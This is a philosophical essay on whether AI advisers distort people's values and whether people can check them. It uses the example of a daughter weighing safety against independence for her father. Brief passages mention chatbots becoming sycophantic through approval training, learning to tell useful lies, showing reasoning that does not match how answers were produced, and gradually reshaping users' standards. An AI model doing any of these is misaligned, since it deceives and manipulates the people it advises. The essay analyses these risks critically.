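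### Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a problem that would remain even if a fully informed counterpart were possible. Full information does not resolve conflicts between a person's desires or determine how far to trust an intuition that clashes with a general principle, so any procedure for idealising someone has to settle these matters in some other way. The result might depend on whether the daughter reflects in a calm hour or just after finding her father on the floor, or on whether she reads the accident statistics before or after she hears from residents of the home. If so, two equally informed versions of her could arrive at different weights.

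Carlsmith looks for a neutral way to choose the procedure and finds none. We cannot learn from the facts why calm should count for more than strong feeling. The daughter's present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Appealing to the views she would hold after being idealised is circular, because we need a procedure to identify those views. Her approval of a procedure afterwards is not enough either, since successful brainwashing could also produce it.

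He illustrates the difficulty with a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this must decide whether reading it would bring insight or corruption, but after reading it they would call the change insight. The daughter's satisfaction with 0.6 after a long conversation with a persuasive AI is weak evidence for the same reason.

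One main reply is that different procedures may converge on the same answer, though nobody knows whether they do. The other is that we can tolerate some disagreement, since nearly all the plausible procedures may still rule out the same things. Carlsmith, for example, thinks few plausible versions of him would devote themselves to eating bricks.

Even with this tolerance, the account can rule out some standards and settle some decisions without identifying one correct weight. In the care decision, suppose the plausible procedures give weights from 0.45 to 0.65. If the only options are the care home and her father's own home, the procedures lead to different choices, because the decision changes at a weight of about 0.56. If the sheltered flat is also available, they all lead to the flat, because it ranks first at any weight between one third and two thirds. A weight of 0.9 would be a mistake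 according to all of them.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers they are free to reject. If he is right, evaluative competence includes making such choices, and an AI that claimed to have calculated the correct weight to give the daughter would be wrong to treat the matter as already settled.

### Authenticity

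If they were better informed, a person might want things they have never cared about. Under accounts based on authenticity, the test is instead whether a judgement fits the values a person already has. Sharma and colleagues use this criterion in their study of Claude conversations. By "values" they mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than preferences that apply only in one. They hold that people must discover these values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement may harm someone even if that judgement is sensible. They do not treat all deference as harmful, noting that children appropriately defer to their parents.

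Suppose the daughter has always cared about people's freedom to run their own lives, and once defended her mother's decision to refuse treatment. A weight of 0.6 that she adopted out of fear would then not fit her values. If she has instead spent her life protecting people who could not protect themselves, 0.6 may fit her values better than the equal weights she began with.

Evaluative competence is the ability to recognise one's deeper values and to notice when a judgement does not fit them. An adviser could strengthen this ability by asking the daughter what her past decisions had in common. It could weaken it by offering a confident verdict before she had formed her own, or by giving her a flattering account of what sort of person she is. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Such regret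 is some evidence of inauthenticity, but a lack of regret is weaker evidence of authenticity, because a person may have absorbed the new standard completely.

Authenticity cannot be all that matters. A cruel person may be entirely true to their values, and people sometimes have good reasons to give up a principle they have held for decades. Treating every departure from deep values as a distortion would mean classing that kind of growth as a mistake.

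### Constructivism

The philosopher Sharon Street proposes a test that uses a person's whole evaluative outlook. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Roughly, a consideration is a reason for someone to do something if, and because, their judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Street does not think that practical reasoning by itself commits everyone to the same moral conclusions, so two people who start from different values may have different reasons.

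The daughter now judges that her father's age is a reason to put safety first. Suppose she also thinks that nobody should move her into a home for her own safety when she is eighty, and sees no relevant difference between the two cases. She then has to give up one of these judgements, and if the rest of her outlook supports the one about herself, the new weight of 0.6 is a mistake. If she thinks her father's failing memory makes his case different, the new weight may still be right.

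On this account, evaluative competence is skill at finding conflicts among one's judgements and resolving them by one's own standards. AI advice could help a great deal, because a chatbot can trace the implications of a principle and compare it with things the user said earlier. But it could also change the outlook the user tests judgements against. If the adviser first persuades the daughter that safety should come first for her too at eighty, then 0.6 no longer conflicts with her view of her own case. After enough such changes, nothing in her outlook would count against 0.6.

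### Moral realism

Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, distinguishes semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative forms of moral realism. Railton calls himself a realist because clear liquids are good for Lonnie whether or not Lonnie believes it, although whether they are good for him depends on what he is like. A stronger form of realism holds that basic moral facts are stance-independent, meaning they do not depend on anyone's attitudes towards moral matters. Non-naturalists add that these facts are additional to the facts of the natural world, as *The despair of normative realism bot* explains.

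If stance-independent realism is true, the daughter could be informed, coherent and true to herself and still be wrong. For example, if a competent adult has a right to decide where he lives, changing the weight from 0.6 back to 0.5 would not correct her standard, because the standard would still lack the limit that this right imposes.

On this view, evaluative competence is the ability to recognise moral facts reliably. An AI adviser might improve a person's competence by presenting unfamiliar arguments or cases that expose a bias. It might also make that person, and millions of other users, confident in a false moral view. It is also unclear whether anyone could test how reliably an adviser recognises moral facts.

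Dale and Saad summarise Street's well-known argument against this kind of realism. Natural selection greatly influenced human values, and there is no reason to think that knowing stance-independent moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths. Dale and Saad compare our situation to that of a person who learns that a pill caused their belief that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has good grounds for it.

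The argument is very controversial, partly because some critics think it would undermine many other beliefs. If the argument succeeds, realists should also doubt moral views that an AI learned from human writing and approval. A constructivist can accept the same evolutionary history without this worry, because on that view creatures with different values would have had different reasons.

### Which worries depend on the account

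The table shows whether the daughter's new weight is open to criticism on each account, depending on how she came to hold it.

| Why she prefers 0.6 | Actual preferences | Informed preferences | Authenticity | Constructivism | Stance-independent realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false forecast about falls | No | Yes | Not for that reason | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure that overrode her deeper values and other judgements | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
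| Good reflection, with nobody's informed, coherent and authentic values against it | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first "No" needs a qualification. If she gives safety a weight of 0.6 only because she wants her father to live long, a false forecast can make that weight a poor way to serve her more basic preference.

A worry about reliability also applies on every account, though it is weakest if only actual preferences count. Suppose the adviser would have argued for 0.4 or 0.6 depending on how the daughter worded her first message, and she would have adopted either number. Her wording would not have changed her father's needs, what she would want if informed, or any moral facts. Unless both weights are acceptable, she can be right only by luck. Someone who thinks that only actual preferences count can object if she uses the adviser's number while still preferring equal weights, but not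 if she comes to prefer whichever number she hears. This is a good reason to think that actual preferences are too weak a criterion.

Worrying about value distortion therefore makes sense without assuming moral realism. Realism is needed for the more radical worry that AI advisers could help everyone become better informed, more consistent and truer to themselves while leading them all further from what is right. It is also needed for the hope that an AI might discover a moral truth that nobody's values would have led them to, however well informed those values were.

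## Can people choose the ends and leave the means to AI?

Whatever makes a standard right or wrong, people could try to protect theirs by keeping AI away from it. The daughter would decide for herself how much safety and independence matter, and her AI adviser would only make forecasts, look for options and carry out plans. As an argument, the proposal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can set a standard before taking advice.
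2. Advice on means leaves that standard untouched.
3. People are competent to set their own standards, or at least entitled to set them.
4. So AI can do the rest without weakening human control over values.

The proposal relies on the AI only to work out how to achieve ends, and leaves the person to judge which ends matter. It fits Hardwig's defence of deference, which covers factual claims and does not automatically extend to judgements about how much weight each value should get. Writers on politics and medicine worked out versions of the proposal long before chatbots existed.

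### Citizens, markets and patients

The philosopher Thomas Christiano develops the idea for democracies in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of the collection *Deliberative Systems*. Few citizens have time to master the details of policy alongside their jobs and families. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) explains that, on his view, they would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to judge the means as well as the aims. Christiano therefore has citizens choose the basic aims, including the trade-offs between values and any limits on what the state may do, and leaves experts and officials to work out how to achieve those aims. For example, economists would estimate whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment, and by how much, and all citizens would decide how much unemployment to accept in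 return for higher pay.

Christiano argues that citizens stay "in the driver's seat" if everyone else faithfully pursues the aims they chose, though he admits this is "a very big if". He thinks shared aims, competition between parties, penalties for getting things wrong, and chains of people with overlapping knowledge can all help. For example, an economist can explain a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator, who explains it to voters, though something gets lost at each step. Someone who consults a chatbot alone has few of these protections.

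In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes giving the experts' role to betting markets. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how a proposed policy would affect it. Some bets would count only if the government adopted the policy, and others only if it did not, so the prices would give an estimate of welfare for each case. If the estimate were clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy would become law.

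Hanson prefers markets to official experts because experts in power might serve their own interests, while a market pays anyone who can correct its mistakes. His evidence includes orange juice futures, whose prices predicted the weather better than government forecasts did. He intends the scheme to be neutral between ideologies, since voters could choose a measure that led to extreme socialism or to a minimal state. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", and he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to reform how democracy gathers information but "leave the value part alone".

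Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) includes a model with the same division of labour. In this informative model, the doctor supplies the facts, the patient chooses by her own values, and the doctor carries out the choice. The last column of the table shows what an AI adviser might do for the daughter under each of the four models.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's task | An AI adviser might |
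|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Much the same as the doctor's | Choose the treatment and get the patient's consent | Recommend the care home and mostly mention facts in its favour |
| Informative | Definite, and known to the patient | Supply the facts and carry out her choice | Describe each option's risks and book the one she picks |
| Interpretive | Unclear or in conflict | Help her work out what she already values | Ask which of her father's routines she would fight to keep |
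| Deliberative | Open to discussion and improvement | Discuss which health-related values are worth pursuing | Argue that she gives safety too much weight |

The informative model suits a patient who knows what she wants and lacks only facts, but the Emanuels think many patients are unsure of their values or want to reconsider them. The Emanuels generally prefer the deliberative model, though they accept that a doctor may have to act paternalistically in an emergency. Their preference is harder to apply to AI, because one company's system could urge the same values on millions of people.

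### Learning what one wants by working out the means

The philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that people choose their ends before considering the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he recalls Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. Some villagers taste a pig that died in a house fire, enjoy it, and from then on burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argues that this would not be absurd if people could value an end without considering what it takes to reach it. In his view, an aim is a provisional plan, which people should expect to revise as they learn what they would have to give up to achieve it.

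A defender of the proposal could answer that the villagers valued both their houses and pork all along, so the fires were already bad by their full standard. This is a fair answer about what people value. But an AI adviser has to work from what a person tells it or what it can infer about her, and nobody can list in advance everything that an unforeseen plan might damage.

Suppose the daughter asks for the safest way to keep her father at home, and the adviser proposes a camera in every room. The idea repels her, and only then does she realise how much his privacy matters to her. If the adviser had arranged everything itself and reported only that the house was now safer, she might not have thought about privacy at all. By delegating the means, she would have lost a chance to find out what her ends were.

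Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), describes another way people work out their ends. They often start with a vague aim and make it specific enough to act on. "Keep Dad independent" might come to mean that he decides who enters his home, or that he manages without hired help. Paid support is compatible with the first but not the second. Each is an interpretation of what independence is, not simply a means to it, so if the AI picks one without asking, it has set part of her standard.

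Richardson makes a similar argument about government in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). Legislatures often give agencies vague aims, so the officials who carry out those aims also help to decide what they are. This is a difficulty for Christiano's division of labour, because he requires citizens' choices to be definite enough to guide policy (*Democracy, Participation, and Information*, 2019), and that is a demanding standard for an election to meet.

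A related problem with Hanson's scheme is that voters can mistake a means for an end. *Futarchy Futurism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests tying government to widely shared long-term goals and reports polls on which ones people favour. A commenter objects that some of these goals are really means, since people want to stop global warming, for example, only because of its effects. If so, anyone who votes for such a goal is also making a forecast, which is the task Hanson wanted to take away from voters.

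People can still set a standard before taking advice. A traveller who must arrive by noon has a definite aim, and seeing the timetable is unlikely to change it. The daughter can also begin with equal weights, as long as she treats them as provisional. Christiano now thinks his model was incomplete without something like this. Citizens need reasonable confidence that society is pursuing their aims, and they may rethink those aims when they see the result.

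He also notices that this creates a puzzle. If power is the ability to get what one wants, and becoming informed changes what one wants, we cannot say how much power people have without assuming something about their real interests. The same problem arises for control over values. An AI might always give the daughter exactly what she asks for while its answers gradually change what she asks for, so getting what she wants would not show that she was in control.

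### Value judgements inside factual advice

The proposal also requires that the daughter can take facts from an adviser without taking its values. Richard Rudner disputed this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
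4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much more evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extends the argument to choices that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for instance, pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides of rat liver tissue. Calling borderline cases cancerous raises the risk of a false alarm about dioxin, while calling them harmless raises the risk of missing a real danger.

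The same trade-off arises when the daughter asks whether it is safe for her father to stay at home. Let *p* be the probability that he will have a serious fall there in the next year. A false alarm would cost *F*, because he would give up his home unnecessarily. A missed danger would cost *M*, because he would stay and be badly hurt. For simplicity, assume that a correct answer costs nothing and that she acts on whatever the adviser tells her. Warning her then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and telling her that he is safe has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The adviser should warn her when the warning costs less, which is when

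*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the adviser estimates the probability of a serious fall at 20%.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Warn above | Answer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | "Safe" |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | "Safe" |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | "Not safe" |

The three answers rest on the same evidence. An adviser that answers "safe" when the chance of danger is 20% is treating a missed danger as at most four times as bad as a false alarm. It applies some ratio even if nobody chose one, because a model could have picked up a cautious or reassuring manner in training.

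This matters even if the daughter's weights never change. Suppose the adviser uses costs of 1 and 9 and tells her that her father's home is not safe. She takes this as a fact and lowers the home's safety score from 5 to 3, which at equal weights is enough to send him to the care home. Her standard is unchanged, as it was meant to be under the proposal, but the decision depended on a view about falls and independence that she never saw and might reject. If the adviser had used equal costs, it would have called the home safe, and her father would have stayed there.

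Thresholds like this are common in automated systems. Hill describes software that acts alone when a model is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. Hill points out that whoever sets the cut-off also decides which decisions people make. Buijsman and colleagues report a breast cancer screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI system examined patients independently, and a patient had further tests if either detected a possible cancer. Requiring both to agree would have caused fewer unnecessary referrals but missed more cancers. Even Hanson's rule has a threshold, because a policy becomes law only when the markets "clearly" favour it. How clear the result must be depends on whether adopting a bad policy is worse than missing a good one.

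Experts face a similar choice in Christiano's model, where they filter out theories that have little support among specialists. A politician may then act on any theory that remains, even without good reasons for preferring it. If some respectable economists expect a policy to destroy jobs and others do not, the evidence alone may not determine whose forecast to use. An adviser that reports only one forecast has made that choice for the person it advises.

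### Choosing the options and the measures

Value judgements also enter when an adviser decides which options to mention. Interfluidity (2024), a blog post on experts in a democracy, argues that experts should present every option that might be reasonable under anyone's values, with its consequences and uncertainties, even when this helps people they think are terrible. This rule protects well against bias, but it is hard to follow completely. If there are 40 care homes within reach, the daughter wants a shortlist, and the adviser cannot make one without some view of what makes a home suitable.

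Christiano leaves it to political parties to offer citizens a wide range of aims to choose from, which also gives parties influence over how citizens choose. In *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Ivanković examines this account in light of choice architecture, the practice of arranging how options appear in ways that affect what people pick. A ranked list has the same sort of influence, even if nothing in it is false. Hill suggests that when people receive work that has already been scored and ranked, they may ask only the questions that the scores raise, though the scores can also direct their attention to cases that need it.

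A rule that AI must be honest would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. *Position* argues that honesty should be a strict limit on AI systems, because a system rewarded only for good outcomes would learn to tell people useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that they keep taking it. But the paper still allows an AI to choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest clinician does, so an adviser could begin every answer with the risk of a broken hip and stay within the limit.

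The adviser also has to measure whatever the daughter says she values. If she asks for safety, it might use the number of recorded falls. A home could reduce that number by keeping residents in their chairs all day, which would also make them weaker. Hanson's critics raise this problem about his measure of welfare. One critic, whom he answers in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* (also on Overcoming Bias), cites Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator stops being reliable once people start to game it. Hanson thinks representatives could improve on national income by including happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. A broader measure leaves out less, but someone then has to decide how much each part counts.

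### The right to decide and skill at deciding

The premise that people are competent, or at least entitled, to set their own standards combines two claims that need separate support. Competence is a skill that people have to different degrees. Someone entitled to decide has authority, so their decision stands even if it is a bad one. An adult of sound mind who refuses a blood transfusion may be making a terrible mistake, but the doctor must still respect the refusal.

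Christiano offers some support for both claims. In the 2012 chapter, he makes a claim about skill, arguing that ordinary life gives people a deep understanding of their values and interests. He also argues that people have more at stake when society chooses its aims than when scholars debate theories, because the choice of aims is much more likely to reflect the interests of one part of society. That is a reason to give everyone a say, whether or not they all choose well. Christiano later accepts that some people are better than others at thinking about society's aims, but says that a society with such varied values has no uncontroversial way to identify those people.

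Other defences of democracy rely almost entirely on authority. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, reports the view that knowing more about political facts does not entitle anyone to decide for others, because nobody has to accept that someone else would be better at deciding what is good for them. *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, an essay published by the London School of Economics, presents a related argument that rule by experts would violate citizens' equal freedom by subjecting some of them to the will of others. But the essay also warns that ignoring expertise can do great harm and can threaten equal freedom itself, for example when a majority's decision violates the rights of a minority.

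Authority has other limits. If the daughter's father is of sound mind, he has the right to decide where he lives, however wise she is about care. She may be entitled to decide only what she will do herself, such as how often she visits or how much she pays. An AI that faithfully applied her standard to where he lives would then be deferring to the wrong person.

A person can also keep the right to decide but lose much of the power to use it. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system that American doctors use to judge whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It uses the patient's whole purchase history, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. Doctors are allowed to prescribe more than the system advises, but those who do risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences.

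Hanson's replies to his critics mostly concern what the alternative would be. Some critics worry that voters are so mistaken about their values that markets would answer the wrong questions. *What Do I Want To Know?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, asks why anyone should trust the critic's judgement about values instead. In his response to Suri, Hanson adds that a reform need not make people vote well on values, as long as it does not make the problem worse. The challenge to the critics is fair, but better means can make the problem worse. When an honest adviser found the daughter two more care options, her mistaken weight led to a larger loss than before.

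The proposal supports different conclusions depending on how we read its premise. If the premise is only that people are entitled to set their standards, AI could do the rest without taking that right away, but people might use the right badly. To conclude that the standards will be good, we would need evidence that people set them well and continue to do so while an AI advises them. Christiano compares citizens who know nothing about politics, as some sceptics describe them, to children in the driver's seat of a car, who are in the right place to control it but do not know how to drive or where to go.

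### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

The obvious reply to Rudner is that advisers should not give verdicts. Richard Jeffrey made this reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One reason is that people use the same finding for different purposes, and the scientist cannot know every use in advance. For example, the evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children.

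An AI adviser could easily follow this advice. It could tell the daughter that the chance of a serious fall is 20%, and that her father should move if she thinks a serious fall would be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary move. She would then see which value judgement the decision depends on, without having to produce an exact ratio. If she is sure that a fall would be about ten times as bad, she doesn't need to know whether the exact figure is nine or eleven.

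Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, so the same problem arises. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that a person can be 20% confident of something without accepting a further claim about their confidence. This seems right about private beliefs, but it helps less with a published figure, because someone still had to decide which records to use, what counts as a serious fall and when to stop checking.

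*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Gregor Betz, 2013) proposes that scientists hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. An adviser that cannot defend a figure of 20% might be able to defend a range of 10% to 30%. If the daughter thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, her threshold is 50%, so her father stays at home wherever in the range the true figure lies. If she thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad, her threshold is 5%, and he moves. But if she thinks it is four times as bad, her threshold of 20% falls in the middle of the range, and the adviser cannot tell her whether he should move.

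Hedging therefore makes advice less useful as well as less dependent on the adviser's values. A range of 2% to 60% is safer to assert than a narrower one, but it would settle hardly any decisions. Buijsman and colleagues also consider measuring an AI system's uncertainty a serious unsolved challenge, and note that these systems can be confidently and wildly wrong. Still, a user who sees a rough probability can apply her own ratio to it, which she cannot do with the word "safe". Jeffrey and Betz give a good answer to the problem of verdicts, but not to the choice of options and measures, since an adviser could report perfectly calibrated probabilities of falls and never mention loneliness.

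### Revising ends in rounds

Dewey's objection suggests a different repair. The daughter could set a provisional standard, ask for advice, revise the standard in light of what she learns, and ask again. Suppose she begins with equal weights, and the adviser recommends the sheltered flat. She then learns that the building does not allow pets, realises that her father must be able to keep his dog, and adds this as a limit. That leaves the care home, which allows pets, and his own home, which is slightly ahead. The advice has helped her learn something about her ends by examining a means.

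With this repair, we can no longer claim that advice on means leaves the standard unchanged. Suppose the adviser describes another fall in each of the next two rounds, and she raises the weight on safety from 0.50 to 0.53 and then to 0.57. Neither change seems important to her, but together they take the weight past 0.56, the point above which the care home scores higher. She approved both changes, just as she did when she added the limit about the dog.

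Working in rounds makes such changes easier to notice, if she writes the weights down. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. A daughter who sees that she has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.57 can at least ask what persuaded her. She may find a good reason, or only that the falls were vivid, so noticing the change is not enough to show whether her standard has improved.

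### What remains of the proposal

People can safely leave the means to AI when their aim is definite, the choice of means has few side effects they might care about, and they can see for themselves whether the means worked. Booking a train that arrives before noon meets these conditions, as do many of the things people ask chatbots to do. Choosing care for a parent does not, because a daughter making that choice will discover some of her aims only when she sees what they require.

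A weaker version of the proposal is still defensible for decisions like hers. She can set a provisional standard, make any changes to it herself, and ask the adviser for probabilities instead of verdicts. She can also ask how it made its shortlist and what it measured. This would protect her authority over whatever part of the decision is hers and probably give her some practice in using her judgement, though it would not show that her judgement was good.

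It would also take more of her time than the original proposal, which appealed to people partly because they have little time. She could save effort by concentrating on the judgements that might change the decision. If the flat had allowed the dog, it would have ranked first at both 0.50 and 0.57, and she would have had little reason to worry about the difference. But to know which judgements matter, she would have to rely on the adviser's scores and its assurance that it had not left out a better option.

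## Can a dependent person check the adviser?

The daughter could reasonably rely on her adviser's scores and shortlist if she had good evidence that the adviser was reliable. The best evidence would come from an independent check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the adviser being tested. Phoning the council for its own list of care homes is an independent check, but asking a chatbot whether it has left out a good home is not.

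The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice knows too little about the subject to rely on their own opinion, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman thinks Hardwig made a layperson's trust look blinder than it has to be. Someone who cannot assess either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one has better reasons than the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for this: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

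### Checking factual advice

Experts' arguments usually rest on claims a novice cannot judge, but a novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

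Smoothness is an even worse guide to whether a chatbot is right, because a chatbot can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer AI explanations made the 301 participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Many chatbots also show the steps they supposedly took to reach an answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that these steps may not match the process that produced the answer, yet they make the system seem worth deferring to because they resemble human reasoning.

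The daughter can also check some of the premises. If the adviser tells her that one man in five in her father's condition has a serious fall each year, she can look up the source. Few people seem to do this. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that less than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written summaries click through to check them.

Agreement among experts can mislead a novice who just counts heads. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a novice who already knows the guru's view gains no evidence from learning that a thousand followers share it. Goldman argues that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when he is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's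 principle holds in general. It might fail if people choose their gurus carefully, because a large following would then be some evidence in the guru's favour.

Chatbots from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so three of them may give the same wrong answer. Calling a nurse at a falls clinic is a better check, provided the nurse's answer doesn't come from the same chatbot.

Credentials show that other experts have assessed someone. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores, exam results and approval by a regulator. Lack and colleagues report a systematic review of studies claiming that AI had outperformed clinicians. The review found that only a tiny fraction of the studies were designed in a way that could support the claim. Lack and colleagues also warn against assuming that a system is broadly competent because it succeeds at a narrow task. For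 example, a high mark in a medical exam is weak evidence that a system can predict falls.

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The daughter may know that her adviser's developer profits when users return, and that training on approval can make a chatbot sycophantic. This gives her reason to be cautious, but it does not help her choose between two chatbots whose developers have the same incentive.

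Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's present answers may still be able to judge some earlier ones, because a claim can be beyond novices at one time and obvious to them later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something about it. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others.

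This kind of check suits AI forecasts well. Lack and colleagues describe a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long its cycle will take. Its owner soon stops trusting it because she can compare each prediction with the clock. The daughter will see only one outcome, so she needs a record covering many families. Developers also replace their models often, so a good record may belong to a system she can no longer use. Checking factual advice is laborious, and she will probably have to trust whoever compiled the record, but she doesn't have to rely on the adviser's own claims about its reliability.

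### Checking advice about values

The adviser also suggests that safety should have a weight of 0.6, and a track record for this kind of judgement is much harder to find. Sarah McGrath (2011) describes a puzzle about moral experts in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*. If there are moral facts, as realists believe, taking an expert's word for them should be as ordinary as taking a geographer's word about a capital city, yet many people find it suspicious to rely on moral experts in this way.

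One explanation, which McGrath has pressed, is that moral advisers' track records cannot be checked independently. Anyone who doubts a weather forecaster can look out of the window the next day, but no later event will show everyone, whatever their moral views, that 0.6 was the right weight. The daughter could go through the adviser's past moral judgements, but she would have to judge them by her own moral views.

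*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion by comparing moral deference with deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself to judge. The comparison fits the daughter, who has no good reason to replace her own weight with the one the adviser suggests unless she has evidence that it judges values better than she does. Whether she should defer even to a moral adviser she knew to be reliable is a separate question.

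Credentials do not solve the problem by themselves, because somebody has to be able to award them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Moral experts do not need anyone else's moral expertise, and the people who do need it in a complicated case know too little to tell whether the advice is correct, so they cannot tell whether the adviser is an expert. Patients are in a similar position with doctors, except that they can often see whether the treatment worked.

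Cholbi (2018) argues that who counts as a moral expert depends on which moral theory is correct. If only consequences matter, the best adviser about care might be the one that forecasts everyone's welfare most accurately, but that adviser might be a poor one if people have rights that good consequences cannot override. Anyone who certified a moral adviser would therefore be taking sides on some of the questions that people want to ask it.

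*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. They disagree about what it consists of, and they have an obvious stake in believing that their training provides it.

Goldman's other kinds of evidence are only partly useful for values. The daughter can follow a moral argument without technical knowledge, but deciding whether it is a good argument takes the same judgement she hoped to get from the adviser. Agreement among similar chatbots is as weak a form of evidence about values as it was about facts. Evidence about interests is still useful. If a company that owns care homes had paid for the adviser, she would have a reason to discount the 0.6, though 0.6 might still be right.

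### Partial checks

She can still test the adviser on moral questions that have clear answers. According to Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, clinical ethicists, who help hospitals with moral problems, agree that patients need the mental capacity to make a decision, that those who have it may make bad decisions or refuse all treatment, and that someone who decides for a patient should "speak the patient's voice". An adviser that recommended moving her father, who was of sound mind, against his will would fail this test. The paper also holds that a clinical ethicist can be competent without settling which moral theory is correct, which is a fair answer to Cholbi on clear cases.

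Failing a test of clear moral cases would be much more informative about an adviser than passing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad at hard moral questions, and that good advisers pass the test 99% of the time and bad ones 90%. A pass raises the probability that this adviser is good from 50% to about 52%, while a failure lowers it to about 9%. The 90% figure is plausible because the clear cases will have appeared many times in a chatbot's training text.

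Consistency is another test that can expose a bad adviser but cannot show that an adviser is good. The daughter could start two conversations with the same facts, but open one with a worry about falls and the other with a worry about loneliness. If the adviser recommends a weight of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second, its recommendation depends on how she opened the conversation, which should not matter. She can see this without knowing the right weight. However, an adviser that recommended 0.8 every time would pass the test even if 0.8 were the wrong weight.

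Many moral questions have factual parts that someone can check. Harvard Medical School's examples include whether a patient has capacity, whether an old document about treatment still reflects the patient's wishes, and whether someone is in pain. If the daughter is wondering whether to override her father's refusal to move, a sound assessment of his capacity may settle most of the matter. But an adviser's accuracy about facts is poor evidence that its value judgements are sound. An adviser with an excellent record of assessing the risk of falls might still give safety too much weight, and its record might lead people to trust its value judgements more than they should.

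A more ambitious test would look at how people's lives go after they follow or reject an adviser's advice. If most families who took the advice grew closer, and most who rejected it came to regret it, that would be some evidence the advice was good. Someone has to decide which changes are improvements, so the test is not neutral, but few standards count misery and estrangement as good. A more serious difficulty is that the families' reports may depend on the advice, just as the daughter's verdict on the care home depended on how she had come to weigh the considerations.

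### The circularity argument

This difficulty arises whenever people judge advice by a standard that the advice has shaped:

1. Without an independent check, a person can judge advice about values only by her own standard.
2. The adviser has helped to shape that standard.
3. So she is likely to approve of the advice even if it is wrong.
4. Approval that is likely whether or not the advice is right is weak evidence that it is right.
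5. So her approval is weak evidence that the advice is right.

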